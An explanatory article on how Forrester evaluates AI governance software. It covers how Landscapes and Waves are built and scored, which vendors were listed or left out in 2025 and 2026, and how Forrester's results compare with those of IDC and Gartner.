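# Forrester's evaluations of AI governance software

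## How Forrester lists and scores software vendors

Forrester Research, a market research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advises companies on buying and using technology. It also sells comparisons of competing products. In 2025 it published two reports on AI governance software, which organisations use to track their AI systems and the risks those systems pose. One report gave an overview of 22 vendors, and the other scored ten of them. In 2026 Forrester published an overview of 30 vendors of what it calls responsible-AI software.

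According to Forrester's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the firm was founded in 1983, had 1,474 employees at the end of 2025 and served more than 1,700 client companies. Most of its income comes from subscriptions, which give a set number of executives access to the research and to calls with the analysts who wrote it. Daily Research News Online's *Forrester Shrinkage Continues* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $396.9 million, including $295.6 million from research. Subscribers hold 11 kinds of role in large companies, including chief information officer and head of security or marketing. Technology vendors also subscribe, and Forrester markets its product comparisons to them as a way to watch their competitors. Forrester says it covers over 2,500 vendors and has a commercial relationship with about half of them.

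AI governance software replaces what Spotlight, a site that summarises analysts' reports, calls "governance-by-spreadsheet and committee". Its core is an inventory of AI systems and their risk assessments. For example, if a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications, an employee registers the model in the software and enters its purpose, its owner and the data behind it. The bank classes the model as high-risk because it affects who gets credit, and the software then requires a risk officer to read the test results and sign off before the model goes live. The software stores the approval with a name and a date. If an audit later finds that a test is missing, the bank uses the same record to assign and track the fix. Not every product sold as AI governance software does all of this. Forrester describes a crowded market in which many different offerings carry the label.

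### Landscapes and Waves

Forrester covers a market with two kinds of report. A Landscape describes the market and lists its "notable vendors" without scoring them. In a Wave, Forrester scores a smaller group of vendors against fixed criteria and sorts them into bands. The Landscape usually comes first. According to *How to Read the Forrester Wave for Text Analytics*, a guide by InMoment, a vendor that has been through the process, Forrester picks the most significant vendors from the Landscape for the Wave.

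The two reports rest on different evidence. According to Forrester's methodology for a Landscape, the analyst defines the market and its main use cases, then sends vendors a questionnaire and gives them about three weeks to complete it. The report's graphics show their answers on revenue, regions, industries and use cases. If a vendor leaves questions blank or doesn't reply, Forrester may still list it and use estimates. The analyst also judges whether the market is emerging, established or mature. The method includes no product demonstration or customer interviews, so vendors are listed because an analyst found them relevant, and much of the information about them comes from the vendors themselves.

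### The steps of a Wave

Under Forrester's published methodology, a Wave takes about 18 weeks from kickoff to publication, and three people share the work. An analyst who knows the market sets the inclusion criteria, evaluation criteria and scoring framework. A research director helps develop them and later reviews every score and vendor profile. A project manager keeps the schedule, deals with the vendors and may sit in on customer calls.

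The analyst first defines the market and sets the criteria a vendor must meet to be included. These criteria differ from one Wave to the next, and the next section gives those for AI governance. For example, a November 2025 Wave covered customer journey management, which is software for mapping and improving how customers deal with a company. According to Spotlight's summary, a vendor needed a standalone product, a significant number of large clients and a presence in several regions. It also needed "mindshare", which meant that Forrester's clients frequently mentioned the product when they discussed purchases and rival vendors named it as a competitor, so a good but little-known product could fail to qualify.

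The analyst also drafts the evaluation criteria, which Forrester intends to be "differentiating, rather than exhaustive". The scorecard may therefore omit a function that every vendor handles equally well, even if buyers depend on it.

At kickoff, Forrester invites the vendors and sends them a questionnaire that contains all the criteria. They have about four weeks to return it and to name reference customers, whom Forrester will ask about the product. Vendors do not learn the criteria's weights until after publication, according to InMoment's guide, which describes the format before 2024. Forrester evaluates only products that are generally available by the questionnaire's due date. On the standard schedule, the report appears about 14 weeks after that date. Forrester does not promise to reflect anything a vendor releases in between, and AI products can change a good deal in that time.

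Over the next two weeks, each vendor briefs the analyst on its strategy and demonstrates its product. The demonstration follows the questionnaire, though Forrester may add scenarios. Forrester then contacts the reference customers. Its methodology allows interviews or surveys, but elsewhere Forrester stresses that it interviews customers "as opposed to relying on surveys". Vendors may not discuss the answers with their references or ask them to change them, and those that do can lose the right to review their scores.

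The analyst then writes down what earns each score on each criterion, scores every vendor and weights the criteria by importance. Forrester describes a "three-point scoring rubric", and Influencer Relations' *Forrester's new Wave*, a critical commentary by a specialist in vendors' dealings with analyst firms, gives the points as 1, 3 and 5. The criteria fall into two groups, current offering (what the product does now) and strategy (such as the vendor's plans, partners and pricing). A group's score is a weighted average, so it can fall between those points. Great Hill Partners' *Company Earns Top Strategy Category Score of 4.5/5* reports one such score, for the vendor Totango in another Wave of late 2025.

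Forrester sends each vendor its initial scores, its band and the text about it six to seven weeks after the questionnaire was due, around week ten or eleven. Vendors may then comment. Once the comments are in and the analyst has finalized the scores, Forrester sends each vendor its final scorecard. Vendors get a courtesy preview of the whole report about five days before publication. By then Forrester no longer accepts new information or complaints, though it reserves the right to correct errors until the report is published.

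### Vendors that decline and vendors that object

A vendor cannot opt out of a Wave. Forrester argues in its participation policy that leaving out an important provider would give buyers an incomplete picture of the market, so it does not consider requests for removal. If a vendor declines to return the questionnaire or give a briefing, the analyst scores it anyway from public information, earlier briefings and interviews with customers whom Forrester finds independently, and may use estimates if needed. The vendor also loses the right to comment on its scorecard or take a dispute to a manager, so even a company that doubts the evaluation does better to take part.

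Vendors that take part can dispute factual errors, such as the analyst missing a feature that the product had at the cut-off. Forrester's review policy treats criteria, scales and weights as the analyst's opinion and does not allow appeals on them. It also does not allow appeals about how the analyst interpreted customer feedback or how another vendor scored. A vendor that cannot settle an admissible dispute with the analyst may go to the research director, and then to a group director and the Wave Center of Excellence, the internal team responsible for the format. Appeals at that level concern process, fairness and method, and Forrester may decline to hear them.

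### What changed in 2024

Forrester changed the format for Waves that began on or after July 1, 2024, including the one on AI governance. When Forrester introduced the Wave more than twenty years ago, it sorted vendors into four bands, with "Risky Bet" at the bottom, and scored them from 0 to 5. The size of a vendor's dot on the graphic represented its market presence, meaning its finances, installed base and distribution.

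Forrester now sorts the vendors in a Wave into three bands: Leader, Strong Performer and Contender. It dropped a fourth, lower band, which was called Challengers in its last years, according to IIAR (2024), the professional body for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts. Contender is now the lowest result a vendor can get, which is easy to miss for anyone who remembers the old scheme or takes the word at face value. Forrester's reasons for the change were that a Wave covers only the top vendors in a market and that three bands fit a three-point rubric. Influencer Relations adds that Challengers had appeared in fewer than 10% of evaluations, and that Forrester expected slightly more Leaders under the new system.

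Customer feedback replaced market presence on the graphic. Under Forrester's rules for quoting the reports, a double ring around a vendor's dot marks a "Customer Favorite", and a single ring marks above-average feedback. In awarding rings, Forrester considers customer satisfaction, whether the vendor supplied as many references as Forrester asked for, how many of them responded, how much of the product they use, whether they include large enterprises, and what it has heard from customers outside the Wave. A well-run customer relations team gives a vendor an advantage on several of these factors. Customer feedback also affects the scores for some criteria, so it can help or hurt a vendor twice.

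Influencer Relations objects that Forrester now gathers less customer evidence, having gone from numerous survey responses per vendor to just three interviews. An interview can go deeper than a survey, but three customers, all chosen by the vendor, are a small sample for judging whether one company's customers are happier than another's.

### How weights move a score

The analyst calculates a vendor's strategy score by multiplying each criterion's score by its weight and adding up the results. The table uses the strategy weights from the customer journey management Wave, as Spotlight lists them, and scores for an imaginary vendor that does well on vision and poorly on pricing. The last two columns show the same vendor after ten points of weight move from vision to pricing.

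| Criterion | Score | Weight | Score × weight | Changed weight | Score × changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Innovation | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Roadmap | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Partner ecosystem | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Pricing flexibility and transparency | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Supporting services and offerings | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.6 |
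| **Strategy score** | | **100%** | **3.4** | **100%** | **3.0** |

The total falls by the weight moved times the gap between the two scores, or 0.10 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. A rival that scores 3 on everything gets 3.0 under either set of weights, so the first vendor leads it by 0.4 under the original weights and ties with it under the new ones, although neither company has changed.

A single criterion can change a vendor's strategy score more than its current offering score. In the same Wave, the current offering score had 20 criteria, each worth between 4% and 8%. Going from 1 to 5 on a 4% criterion would add 0.16 to that score, while the same increase on vision, which was worth 20% of the strategy score, would add 0.8. Vision is also harder to check than whether a product can import data, so much of the strategy score depends on a few of the analyst's more subjective judgments.

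### Judgment and safeguards

The analyst who sets the weights also picks the criteria and, according to the methodology, writes the scale explanations during the scoring phase, after the vendors have submitted their answers. Forrester says the analyst scores each offering against the others in the evaluation. A 5 therefore means strong for this group, and a buyer cannot compare it with a 5 from a Wave on another market. The vendors supply the reference customers and have an incentive to choose satisfied ones. Forrester's analysts may speak to other customers, but the methodology requires this only "if necessary".

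Forrester openly describes its analysts as "skilled at making judgment calls", and it publishes the rules for its evaluations. The research director reviews all scores. From kickoff to publication, the analyst must turn down inquiries and advisory work from vendors under evaluation if they concern the same market. Senior executives and account managers, who have the most reason to worry about losing a contract, must stay out of the process and pass any vendor's request back to the research team. Forrester says disappointed vendors have threatened to take their business elsewhere, pursued legal action and attacked the firm in public.

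These rules work fairly well to prevent a vendor from buying a better score during an evaluation, but they have gaps. The ban on advice covers one analyst and one market for about 18 weeks, and the methodology does not stop a vendor from paying for that analyst's time in the months before kickoff, when the vendor could learn what the analyst values. The research director who reviews the scores also helped to build the framework behind them. Vendors cannot contest the weights, so the main outside check on the weights comes from subscribers, who can see each Wave's criteria, scales and scores and adjust the results to their own priorities. For example, a bank that cares more about pricing than vision can see whether the ranking changes.

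## Which AI governance vendors Forrester listed and which it scored

Forrester was writing about AI governance software almost five years before it scored any. In August 2020, its *Who Is Responsible For Responsible AI?* announced a forthcoming report on vendors that help companies build and test AI systems they can trust. Its examples of AI going wrong included a visa-processing algorithm that Britain's Home Office had just abandoned after accusations of racism. Forrester had already published reports on harmful bias, explaining what models do, and accountability, including accountability for AI that a company gets from outside suppliers.

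The vendor report, *New Tech: Responsible AI Solutions, Q4 2020*, came out that autumn. It included BasisAI (2020), a Singapore firm whose platform helped data scientists build and run machine-learning models and detect unintended bias in them. In *Demand For Ethical AI Is Rising*, the Forrester analyst Purcell (2021) described an "emerging crop" of technologies for fairness, explainability, accountability and privacy. Purcell expected the market for responsible-AI software to double in 2022, according to the vendor Monitaur's summary of a press interview, *AI, Automation Predictions for 2022* (2021).

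BasisAI's product was mainly for the people who build models. By 2025, however, Forrester was defining the market as software for keeping an inventory of AI systems and assessing their risks, which involves compliance staff as much as engineers. There is no sign of an earlier Wave on this market, or of any Forrester list of its vendors from 2022, 2023 or 2024.

### Two forecasts that differ sixteenfold

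Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will grow at a compound annual rate of 30%, reaching $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. Forrester attributes the growth to the spread of generative AI, new regulation such as the EU's AI Act, and pressure on companies to show that their AI is reliable.

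Gartner, a larger research firm that competes with Forrester, forecasts a far smaller market of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030 (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, 2026).

Forrester's and Gartner's forecasts differ mainly because the firms disagree about how big the market is now, which depends on what each one counts. Forrester's forecast of 30% annual growth to $15.8 billion implies spending of about $3.3 billion in 2024 and $5.5 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is already 11 times Gartner's. Forrester's faster growth after that widens the ratio to about 16, if Gartner's "more than $1 billion" means only slightly more.

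Forrester seems to count more kinds of software than Gartner. It expects tools for governing models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge with AI governance software into one product, whereas Gartner describes specialised platforms and separates them from the general compliance software that companies already own. If a company pays for a data catalogue that includes an AI governance module, a broad count could include some or all of that payment, while a count of specialised platforms would leave it out. Neither firm's announcement lists the products behind its total, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from definitions. Gartner's figure is also a little unclear, because Gartner describes the $1 billion both as spending on AI governance and as "total compliance spend".

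Other lists define the market differently, so a vendor can appear on one and not another. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, covers auditors and consultants as well as software companies, but leaves out vendors that sell only a single-purpose tool such as model evaluation.

### The 2025 Landscape

Forrester published *The AI Governance Solutions Landscape, Q2 2025* in April 2025. According to ModelOp (2025), one of the companies listed, the report gives an overview of 22 vendors and is meant to help people in charge of AI understand what value to expect from the software and find possible suppliers.

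Public sources confirm seven of the 22 vendors. ModelOp, Monitaur (2025), Zenity and Superwise (2025) each announced their inclusion, and Superwise also named three larger companies: IBM, DataRobot and Collibra. ModelOp grew out of software for managing models after they are built. Monitaur is a Boston firm that concentrates on insurers, and Zenity sells security for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software). Superwise's software monitors AI systems and restricts what they can do. DataRobot is best known for software that builds machine-learning models, and Collibra for data catalogues, which record what data a company holds and who is responsible for it.

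Even these seven sell quite different things. An insurer that wants a record of its pricing models and a bank that wants to stop an AI agent from leaking customer data could both find vendors in the Landscape, but probably not the same ones. This is why a Landscape sorts vendors by use case. Public accounts of the 2025 report do not list its use cases, but they describe what Forrester thought the software should do. Zenity mentions a central repository of approved AI systems, automated policies, and control over who may use which AI. ModelOp (2025) adds that the software should let separate teams work on AI without the company losing control, and track each system throughout its life.

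### How 22 became ten

For the Wave, Forrester narrowed the field to ten. Spotlight's summary gives four of Forrester's requirements, and there may have been others:

- Large companies had to consider the vendor alongside its rivals when they shopped for AI governance software.
- The product had to be on sale and complete enough to support a whole governance programme, covering responsible AI, regulatory compliance, privacy and security.
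- Forrester's large clients had to mention the vendor often in their inquiries and in advisory or consulting work.
- Other vendors had to recognise it as a competitor.

Only the second requirement concerns the product. The others measure how well known the vendor is to buyers, Forrester's clients or rivals.

Forrester also ignored anything released after May 14, 2025, which was exactly four weeks after Superwise announced its place in the Landscape. Vendors normally get about four weeks to answer the Wave questionnaire, so Forrester probably invited them at about the time the Landscape came out. If so, a little-known vendor had no time to use its listing to attract the client inquiries that might have got it into the Wave.

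Spotlight's summary also explains why Forrester left out three vendors. Alation, which sells data catalogues, had added a catalogue of AI systems and a way to manage AI policies, but released them after the cut-off. Forrester knew the company well enough to name it a Leader in its Wave on data governance that same quarter. In a market this young, a product can miss the cut-off by a few weeks and be left out of the published comparison until the next Wave.

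OneTrust, which is known for privacy software, fell short on both client mentions and product completeness. Later that year, it was a Leader in Forrester's Wave on privacy management software, and it advertises the highest possible score on seven of that Wave's eight AI-related criteria. The two results are compatible because Forrester evaluated how well privacy software deals with AI in the later Wave, and whether a product could run a whole AI governance programme in the earlier one.

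ModelOp's exclusion is harder to defend. Forrester acknowledged that the company had turned its older software into a broad AI governance product. It cited market presence and client mentions as its reasons for the exclusion and did not criticise the product. ModelOp names FINRA (which oversees American brokers), Procter & Gamble and the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb among its customers. A buyer who relied on the Wave alone would not have seen a score for ModelOp's product.

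### Do client mentions favour famous vendors?

ModelOp's case supports the objection that if clients have to bring up a vendor before it can qualify, the Wave will tend to confirm what they already know. Forrester's coverage may reinforce this effect, because clients who read about a vendor in one report may ask the analysts about it and so help it qualify for the next.

Forrester included Monitaur (2025), a small specialist, in the Wave but left out OneTrust, a much better-known company. It evidently chose vendors that clients associated with AI governance in particular, and a small firm can meet that test by being prominent in one industry.

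But by June 2025, Gartner, 451 Research and MarketsandMarkets, among others, had covered Monitaur. Its inclusion shows that a company doesn't have to be big to get in, but ModelOp's exclusion suggests that a good product must first attract attention.

The rule is still defensible. Forrester writes for large companies, and its summary describes buyers who want to release 50 or more models and applications a month. Those buyers have reason to prefer a vendor that others like them have already considered. The rule is less helpful to buyers looking for something new, who would do better to start from the Landscape.

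Spotlight also lists declining to take part in the full evaluation as a reason for a vendor's absence. This seems to conflict with Forrester's participation policy, under which vendors cannot opt out and the analyst scores those that decline from other evidence. Forrester may make exceptions when it has too little evidence, or the summary may be loosely worded. The summary names no vendor left out for this reason.

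### The ten vendors in the Wave

Public sources confirm four of the ten vendors. Credo AI, which sells only AI governance software and related advice, announced its inclusion, as did IBM (for watsonx.governance), Collibra and Monitaur. The other six are unconfirmed. The full list is in the report, and IBM and Collibra both offer copies, IBM's in return for registration, but their public pages do not name the other vendors. Being listed in the Landscape, as DataRobot was, does not establish that a vendor is one of the six.

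Holistic AI, another AI governance company, is a natural candidate, but there is no confirmation that either 2025 report included it. The company publicises recognition from research firms. Holistic AI's *Analyst Coverage*, a page from before the 2025 reports, lists several mentions by Gartner and one by Avasant. On August 20, 2025, a week before Monitaur announced its Wave result, Holistic AI (2025) announced a listing by IDC. In 2026 it advertised its place among the 13 vendors in Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance, Gartner's counterpart to the Wave.

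Given these habits, Holistic AI would probably have advertised a good Forrester result, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it didn't get one. It is weaker evidence that Forrester left the company out, since a vendor has little reason to publicise a poor score. Holistic AI is not among the three vendors whose exclusion Forrester explained.

The table covers the vendors that public sources connect with either report, along with Holistic AI.

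| Vendor | Best known for | In the 2025 Landscape | In the 2025 Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Broad range of business software | Yes | Yes |
| Collibra | Data catalogues | Yes | Yes |
| Monitaur | AI governance for insurers | Yes | Yes |
| Credo AI | AI governance | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| ModelOp | Managing models in use | Yes | No |
| DataRobot | Building machine-learning models | Yes | Unconfirmed |
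| Superwise | Monitoring AI systems | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zenity | Security for AI agents | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Alation | Data catalogues | Unconfirmed | No |
| OneTrust | Privacy software | Unconfirmed | No |
| Holistic AI | AI governance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Credo AI was very likely in the Landscape, since Forrester usually draws a Wave's vendors from it.

### The 2026 Landscape and the turn to AI agents

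On April 30, 2026, Forrester published *The Responsible AI Solutions Landscape, Q2 2026*, returning to the name it had used in 2020. Forrester gave two reasons for the report. In its 2025 survey, 78% of people who make decisions about AI said their organisation already had generative or predictive AI in production, often with poor governance. Buyers also needed help navigating the crowded market.

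Forrester's 2026 definition of responsible-AI solutions covers any software that makes an organisation's AI "explainable, accountable, and trustworthy". Explainability includes being able to trace and interpret what a system did. Accountability means managing risks, including legal ones, and deciding who is responsible for the outcome. Trustworthiness covers fairness, robustness and human oversight. This definition describes the qualities an AI system should have, whereas the 2025 Wave's definition described what the software does, such as cataloguing systems and assessing risk. A tool that only explains a model's decisions, with no inventory or audit functions, therefore fits the 2026 definition more easily than the 2025 one.

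According to RecordPoint's *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer*, the report lists 30 vendors and maps the market across nine use cases and fifteen functions. Forrester had changed the market's name and definition, so the rise from 22 vendors to 30 does not measure growth. Public sources confirm three of the 30: RecordPoint, which sells records and data management software; Airia, which sells software for overseeing AI agents; and ModelOp (2026).

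The largest change of emphasis concerns agents. Airia (2026) reports that Forrester mainly criticises organisations for checking their AI at set times and reacting to problems afterwards, instead of monitoring whole systems continuously. For example, an agent that handles refunds might read a customer's record, change an entry in the billing system and email the customer, with each step depending on the one before. Even if a risk officer tests the agent before launch and reviews it every quarter, it may issue hundreds of wrong refunds between reviews if it starts misreading records. Continuous oversight would require software that follows each step and can stop the agent or reverse its actions. Forrester calls the ability to do this in real time, across several systems, the market's top disruptor.

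Airia and RecordPoint both sell products for this purpose, so they have a commercial reason to stress the point, but their accounts of Forrester's criticism match closely. The 2025 Landscape had already included Zenity and stressed observability, the ability to see what an AI system is doing, so the idea was not entirely new. But in Forrester's 2025 survey, as RecordPoint reports it, only 24% of organisations were adopting tools to observe their AI or planned to do so within a year, slightly fewer than the 27% that were training technical staff in responsible AI or planned to.

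## What the 2025 Wave measured and how vendors scored

Michele Goetz, a vice president and principal analyst at Forrester, led the 2025 Wave on AI governance software. Goetz scored ten vendors on 19 criteria, 13 for the current offering and six for strategy. Collibra lists all 19 by name. Forrester's definitions are in the full report, so the table explains the 13 current-offering criteria using their usual industry meanings.

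| Current offering criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI asset catalog | An inventory of AI systems, with the purpose and owner of each |
| ModelOps/AIOps | Putting models into use, updating them and retiring them |
| AI observability | Seeing how a running system behaves and whether it is getting worse |
| AI policy management | Writing rules for AI and applying them to particular systems |
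| AI quality and testing workflows | Arranging tests, such as tests for bias, and sending the results to the people who approve systems |
| AI regulatory compliance audit | Checking AI systems against the law and collecting the evidence |
| AI utilization monitoring | Tracking who uses which AI, and how much |
| AI policy compliance audit | Checking AI systems against the organisation's own rules |
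| Integration and interoperability | Connecting to the customer's other software |
| AI accelerators | Ready-made templates and components that shorten set-up |
| AI regulations, security, and privacy accelerators | Ready-made material for specific rules, such as a questionnaire for the EU's AI Act |
| Data governance | Recording where data comes from, how good it is and who may use it |
| User interface and user experience | How easy the product is to use |

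Several of these sound alike. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments. Observability tools would show that the predictions had worsened after a change to the booking system. Utilization monitoring would show that two clinics had stopped using the model. A policy compliance audit would find that staff had skipped the yearly bias test the hospital's own rules require. A regulatory compliance audit would check the model's documents against the law.

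The six strategy criteria are vision, innovation, roadmap (what the vendor plans to release), partner ecosystem, adoption, and pricing flexibility and transparency. Five of them also appeared in the customer journey management Wave. For AI governance, Forrester scored adoption instead of supporting services, which favours vendors that already have many large customers over those that offer a lot of hands-on help.

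The criteria weights are not public. Equal weights would make each product criterion worth 7.7% of the current offering score and each strategy criterion worth 16.7% of the strategy score. Forrester did not weight the criteria equally in the customer journey management Wave, so it probably didn't in this one either.

### The four confirmed results

Credo AI and IBM were the only Leaders, according to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025*. Collibra and Monitaur were Strong Performers. No public source gives the bands of the other six vendors, but each must have been a Strong Performer or a Contender.

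Credo AI received a 5 on 12 of the 19 criteria. Goetz wrote that the company "focuses on AI governance, full stop" and that large global companies had adopted its product more than any other. Goetz rated its asset catalog, policy management, policy compliance audit, accelerators and interface superior, and found that they fit together into a sensible workflow. Goetz recommended the product to companies that are moving beyond AI pilot projects, face heavy regulation or run sophisticated models. On strategy, Credo AI quotes Goetz as crediting its customer relationships, teaching and advocacy of responsible AI.

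Much less is public about IBM, the other Leader. IBM advertises the placement of its product, watsonx.governance, but gives no scores and doesn't quote Forrester's profile. Spotlight describes the Leaders in general as strong in "asset and controls management, transparency, and risk management". Goetz used the same words about Credo AI, so they may not be a useful description of IBM.

Forrester praised Collibra for letting customers govern AI systems and manage policies in one place. It singled out the link between the AI asset catalog and Collibra's older data governance tools, which shows customers which data each AI system uses. Customers Forrester consulted liked that they could find and reuse AI assets their company had already approved. Forrester also thought Collibra's strategy suited chief data officers, who increasingly take charge of AI governance. Collibra doesn't publish its scores.

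Monitaur received the highest possible score on three criteria: vision, pricing flexibility and transparency, and AI accelerators. Forrester noted its focus on insurance and found its pricing well suited to new uses of AI and to growth. It was also a Customer Favorite, and Monitaur says in *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* that it was the only one in the Wave. If so, neither Leader was a Customer Favorite. Credo AI had the widest adoption among large companies, but Forrester judged the feedback from customers of Monitaur, a much smaller firm, to be better. A specialist that serves one industry may find it easier to please its customers, and Forrester may have interviewed only three of Monitaur's.

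None of the four vendors publicises any criticism from its profile. The best public clue to a vendor's weaknesses is therefore the criteria missing from its list of top scores. Only Credo AI's list is long enough for the gaps to form a pattern.

### Credo AI's scorecard

| | Highest possible score | Not among the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current offering | Asset catalog; policy management; quality and testing workflows; regulatory compliance audit; policy compliance audit; both kinds of accelerator; user interface | ModelOps/AIOps; observability; utilization monitoring; integration and interoperability; data governance |
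| Strategy | Vision; innovation; partner ecosystem; adoption | Roadmap; pricing flexibility and transparency |

Credo AI's top product scores are mostly for keeping records, setting rules and checking that people follow them. Three of the five missing product criteria concern AI systems that are already running, and the other two concern the data and software around them. The scorecard suggests the product is better for deciding whether a system should go live than for monitoring it afterwards.

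This matches the company's own priorities. In *Credo AI Named a Leader in The Forrester Wave™* (Jana, 2025), founder Navrina Singh says the company has long put policy management and depth in compliance first. However, the gap could become a bigger disadvantage, because in its 2026 Landscape Forrester put more emphasis on overseeing AI continuously while it runs.

Credo AI scored 5 for its partner ecosystem but apparently less for integration. The partner ecosystem criterion covers business relationships, such as the company's partnership with Microsoft, while integration covers how well the software connects to other products. A buyer could easily assume that a vendor with strong partners also integrates well.

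Credo AI does not publish its scores on the seven missing criteria. On a scale of 1, 3 and 5, each is presumably a 3 or a 1. A 3 on observability would mean the tool is adequate, but if the score is a 1, a buyer might look for a second product.

Even so, the top scores limit the possible totals. The next table gives the lowest and highest possible totals for Credo AI and Monitaur, assuming that each company advertised every 5 it received and that all criteria in a group had equal weight. For example, Credo AI's lowest possible current offering score comes from eight 5s and five 1s, or 45 ÷ 13 = 3.46.

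| Vendor | Current offering, lowest to highest | Strategy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | 3.46 to 4.23 | 3.67 to 4.33 |
| Monitaur | 1.31 to 3.15 | 2.33 to 3.67 |

Under equal weights, Credo AI would rank above Monitaur whatever the unpublished scores are, because its lowest possible score is higher than Monitaur's highest on current offering and equal to it on strategy. Forrester's actual weights could change the strategy result, since Monitaur scored 5 on pricing and Credo AI apparently did not.

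### Do governance specialists make better products?

Forrester divided the vendors into those that came from compliance, security or data governance and newcomers founded to govern AI. According to Spotlight, Forrester found that starting with governance as the core mission best predicted how complete a vendor's capabilities were, how effective its AI governance was and how flexible its planned features were. Forrester advised buyers to look into a vendor's history before choosing.

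The four confirmed placements don't show a link between a vendor's origin and its placement. Credo AI and Monitaur both began as AI governance companies, and one was named a Leader and the other a Strong Performer. IBM and Collibra both started in other businesses, and they also received one placement of each kind. Goetz saw full scores and demonstrations for all ten vendors, so the other six may show a link. But ten companies are too few to separate the effects of origin from those of size, age or funding.

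IBM is the most awkward case, since it sold many other kinds of software long before AI governance. Spotlight says that most Leaders either specialise in AI governance or have applied their own good practice to their products. The second description probably refers to IBM, but it also makes the finding hard to disprove, because almost any successful vendor could say that it follows good practice in its own products.

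The choice of criteria could also explain part of the result. Forrester measured completeness against its own list, much of which covers work that governance specialists set out to do. It scored audits twice, once for the law and once for a company's own policies, and it also scored accelerators twice. Credo AI got a 5 on all four.

If Credo AI scored a 3 on each of its five missing product criteria, its average under equal weights would be 4.23. A rival with the opposite profile, a 5 on those five and a 3 on the other eight, would average 3.77. If Forrester merged the two audit criteria into one and the two accelerator criteria into another, the averages would be 4.09 and 3.91. Credo AI's lead would shrink from 0.46 to 0.18 without any change to either product. Forrester may have given the paired criteria lower weights to avoid this, but outsiders could check only if the weights were public.

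Forrester can fairly answer that a comparison of governance software should mostly score governance. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the claim about prediction, since governance specialists will tend to look more complete on a list built around governance tasks.

Collibra came from data catalogues, and Forrester praised its catalogue and data governance. Credo AI came from policy and compliance, where it got most of its top product scores. A vendor's origin seems to be a good guide for buyers to which parts of its product are strong. That is easier to believe than the broader claim that specialists are better overall.

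### What the criteria leave out

All 13 product criteria rate tools, workflows or ease of use. None measures whether customers' AI systems cause less harm after the purchase. A vendor can get a 5 for testing workflows because its product schedules bias tests and sends the results to the right manager, even if its customers' models remain as biased as before. The customer feedback doesn't fill this gap, because it comes from the companies that bought the software, not from the people whose loans or insurance claims their AI decides.

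Customers mostly report that the software saves time. Credo AI quotes the head of AI risk at a biotech company, who says reviews take 60% less time. It also quotes the chief data scientist of AdeptID, which makes job-matching software, who reports complying with the EU's AI Act at least ten times faster than by hand. Even if these figures are right, they don't show whether reviews are faster because the software removed pointless paperwork or because people looked less closely.

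Like Forrester's Wave, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) does not measure harm. Its 13 capabilities include risk scoring, evidence collection and tracking the value that AI brings to the business.

In the Wave's defense, a buyer's guide is meant to compare products. Whether an AI system hurts anyone depends on what the customer uses it for, how competent its staff are and whether they act on warnings. A vendor that sells to hospitals could have a worse record than one that sells to advertising companies, even if its software is better. Companies also rarely share records of AI failures with research firms. Forrester (2026) described a different Wave, on AI platforms, as "a starting point, not a verdict".

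This reply is convincing about the product scores, but it doesn't address the claim that a vendor's core mission predicts "AI governance effectiveness". If effectiveness means having the right features, the claim largely repeats the one about completeness. If it means that AI systems turn out safer, none of the criteria could be used to test it.

The criteria also don't name AI from outside suppliers or AI agents, though Forrester considered both important. It told buyers to look for help in assessing suppliers' AI and noted that companies were acquiring more agents. The asset catalog or the audits may cover these subjects, but no single score shows a buyer how well a product helps vet suppliers' AI. A year later, Gartner assessed agent governance as a separate use case.

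### How other research firms rank the market

Three other firms have since assessed the market. IBM is the only vendor known to have reached the top group in more than one of the four assessments, including the Wave. The table shows how the four vendors with confirmed Wave results did in the other assessments, along with two vendors that Forrester left out.

| Vendor | Forrester, August 2025 | IDC, December 2025 | Chartis, January 2026 | Gartner, June 2026 |
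|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Leader | Leader | Included, place unconfirmed | Leader |
| Credo AI | Leader | Unconfirmed | Included, place unconfirmed | Visionary |
| Monitaur | Strong Performer | Unconfirmed | Category leader | Visionary |
| Collibra | Strong Performer | Unconfirmed | Not included | Not included |
| OneTrust | Not included | Unconfirmed | Not included | Visionary |
| ModelOp | Not included | Unconfirmed | Not included | Visionary |

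Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy (2025) assessed 20 vendors for the market research firm IDC in *IDC MarketScape*. Microsoft, IBM and the data science company Dataiku were Leaders, according to Berman (2026) in *Dataiku named a Leader for Unified AI Governance in IDC Marketscape 2025-2026*. IDC required at least 25 customers worldwide and a product that had been on sale for a year. These conditions are easier to check than Forrester's requirement that clients mention a vendor often. IDC defined the market as software that covers the whole life of a model, including monitoring. Microsoft's entry combined four products, two of them for security and access control. IDC's main reservation about Microsoft was that customers might become too dependent on it.

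Gartner's Magic Quadrant rates its 13 vendors on vision and ability to execute. According to OneTrust, the Leaders were IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo, with IBM highest on both measures. Credo AI and Monitaur were Visionaries, a group with stronger vision than execution. OneTrust and ModelOp were also Visionaries but rated higher on execution, although Forrester had left both out of its Wave a year earlier. Their products may have improved since then, or Gartner may have valued different things.

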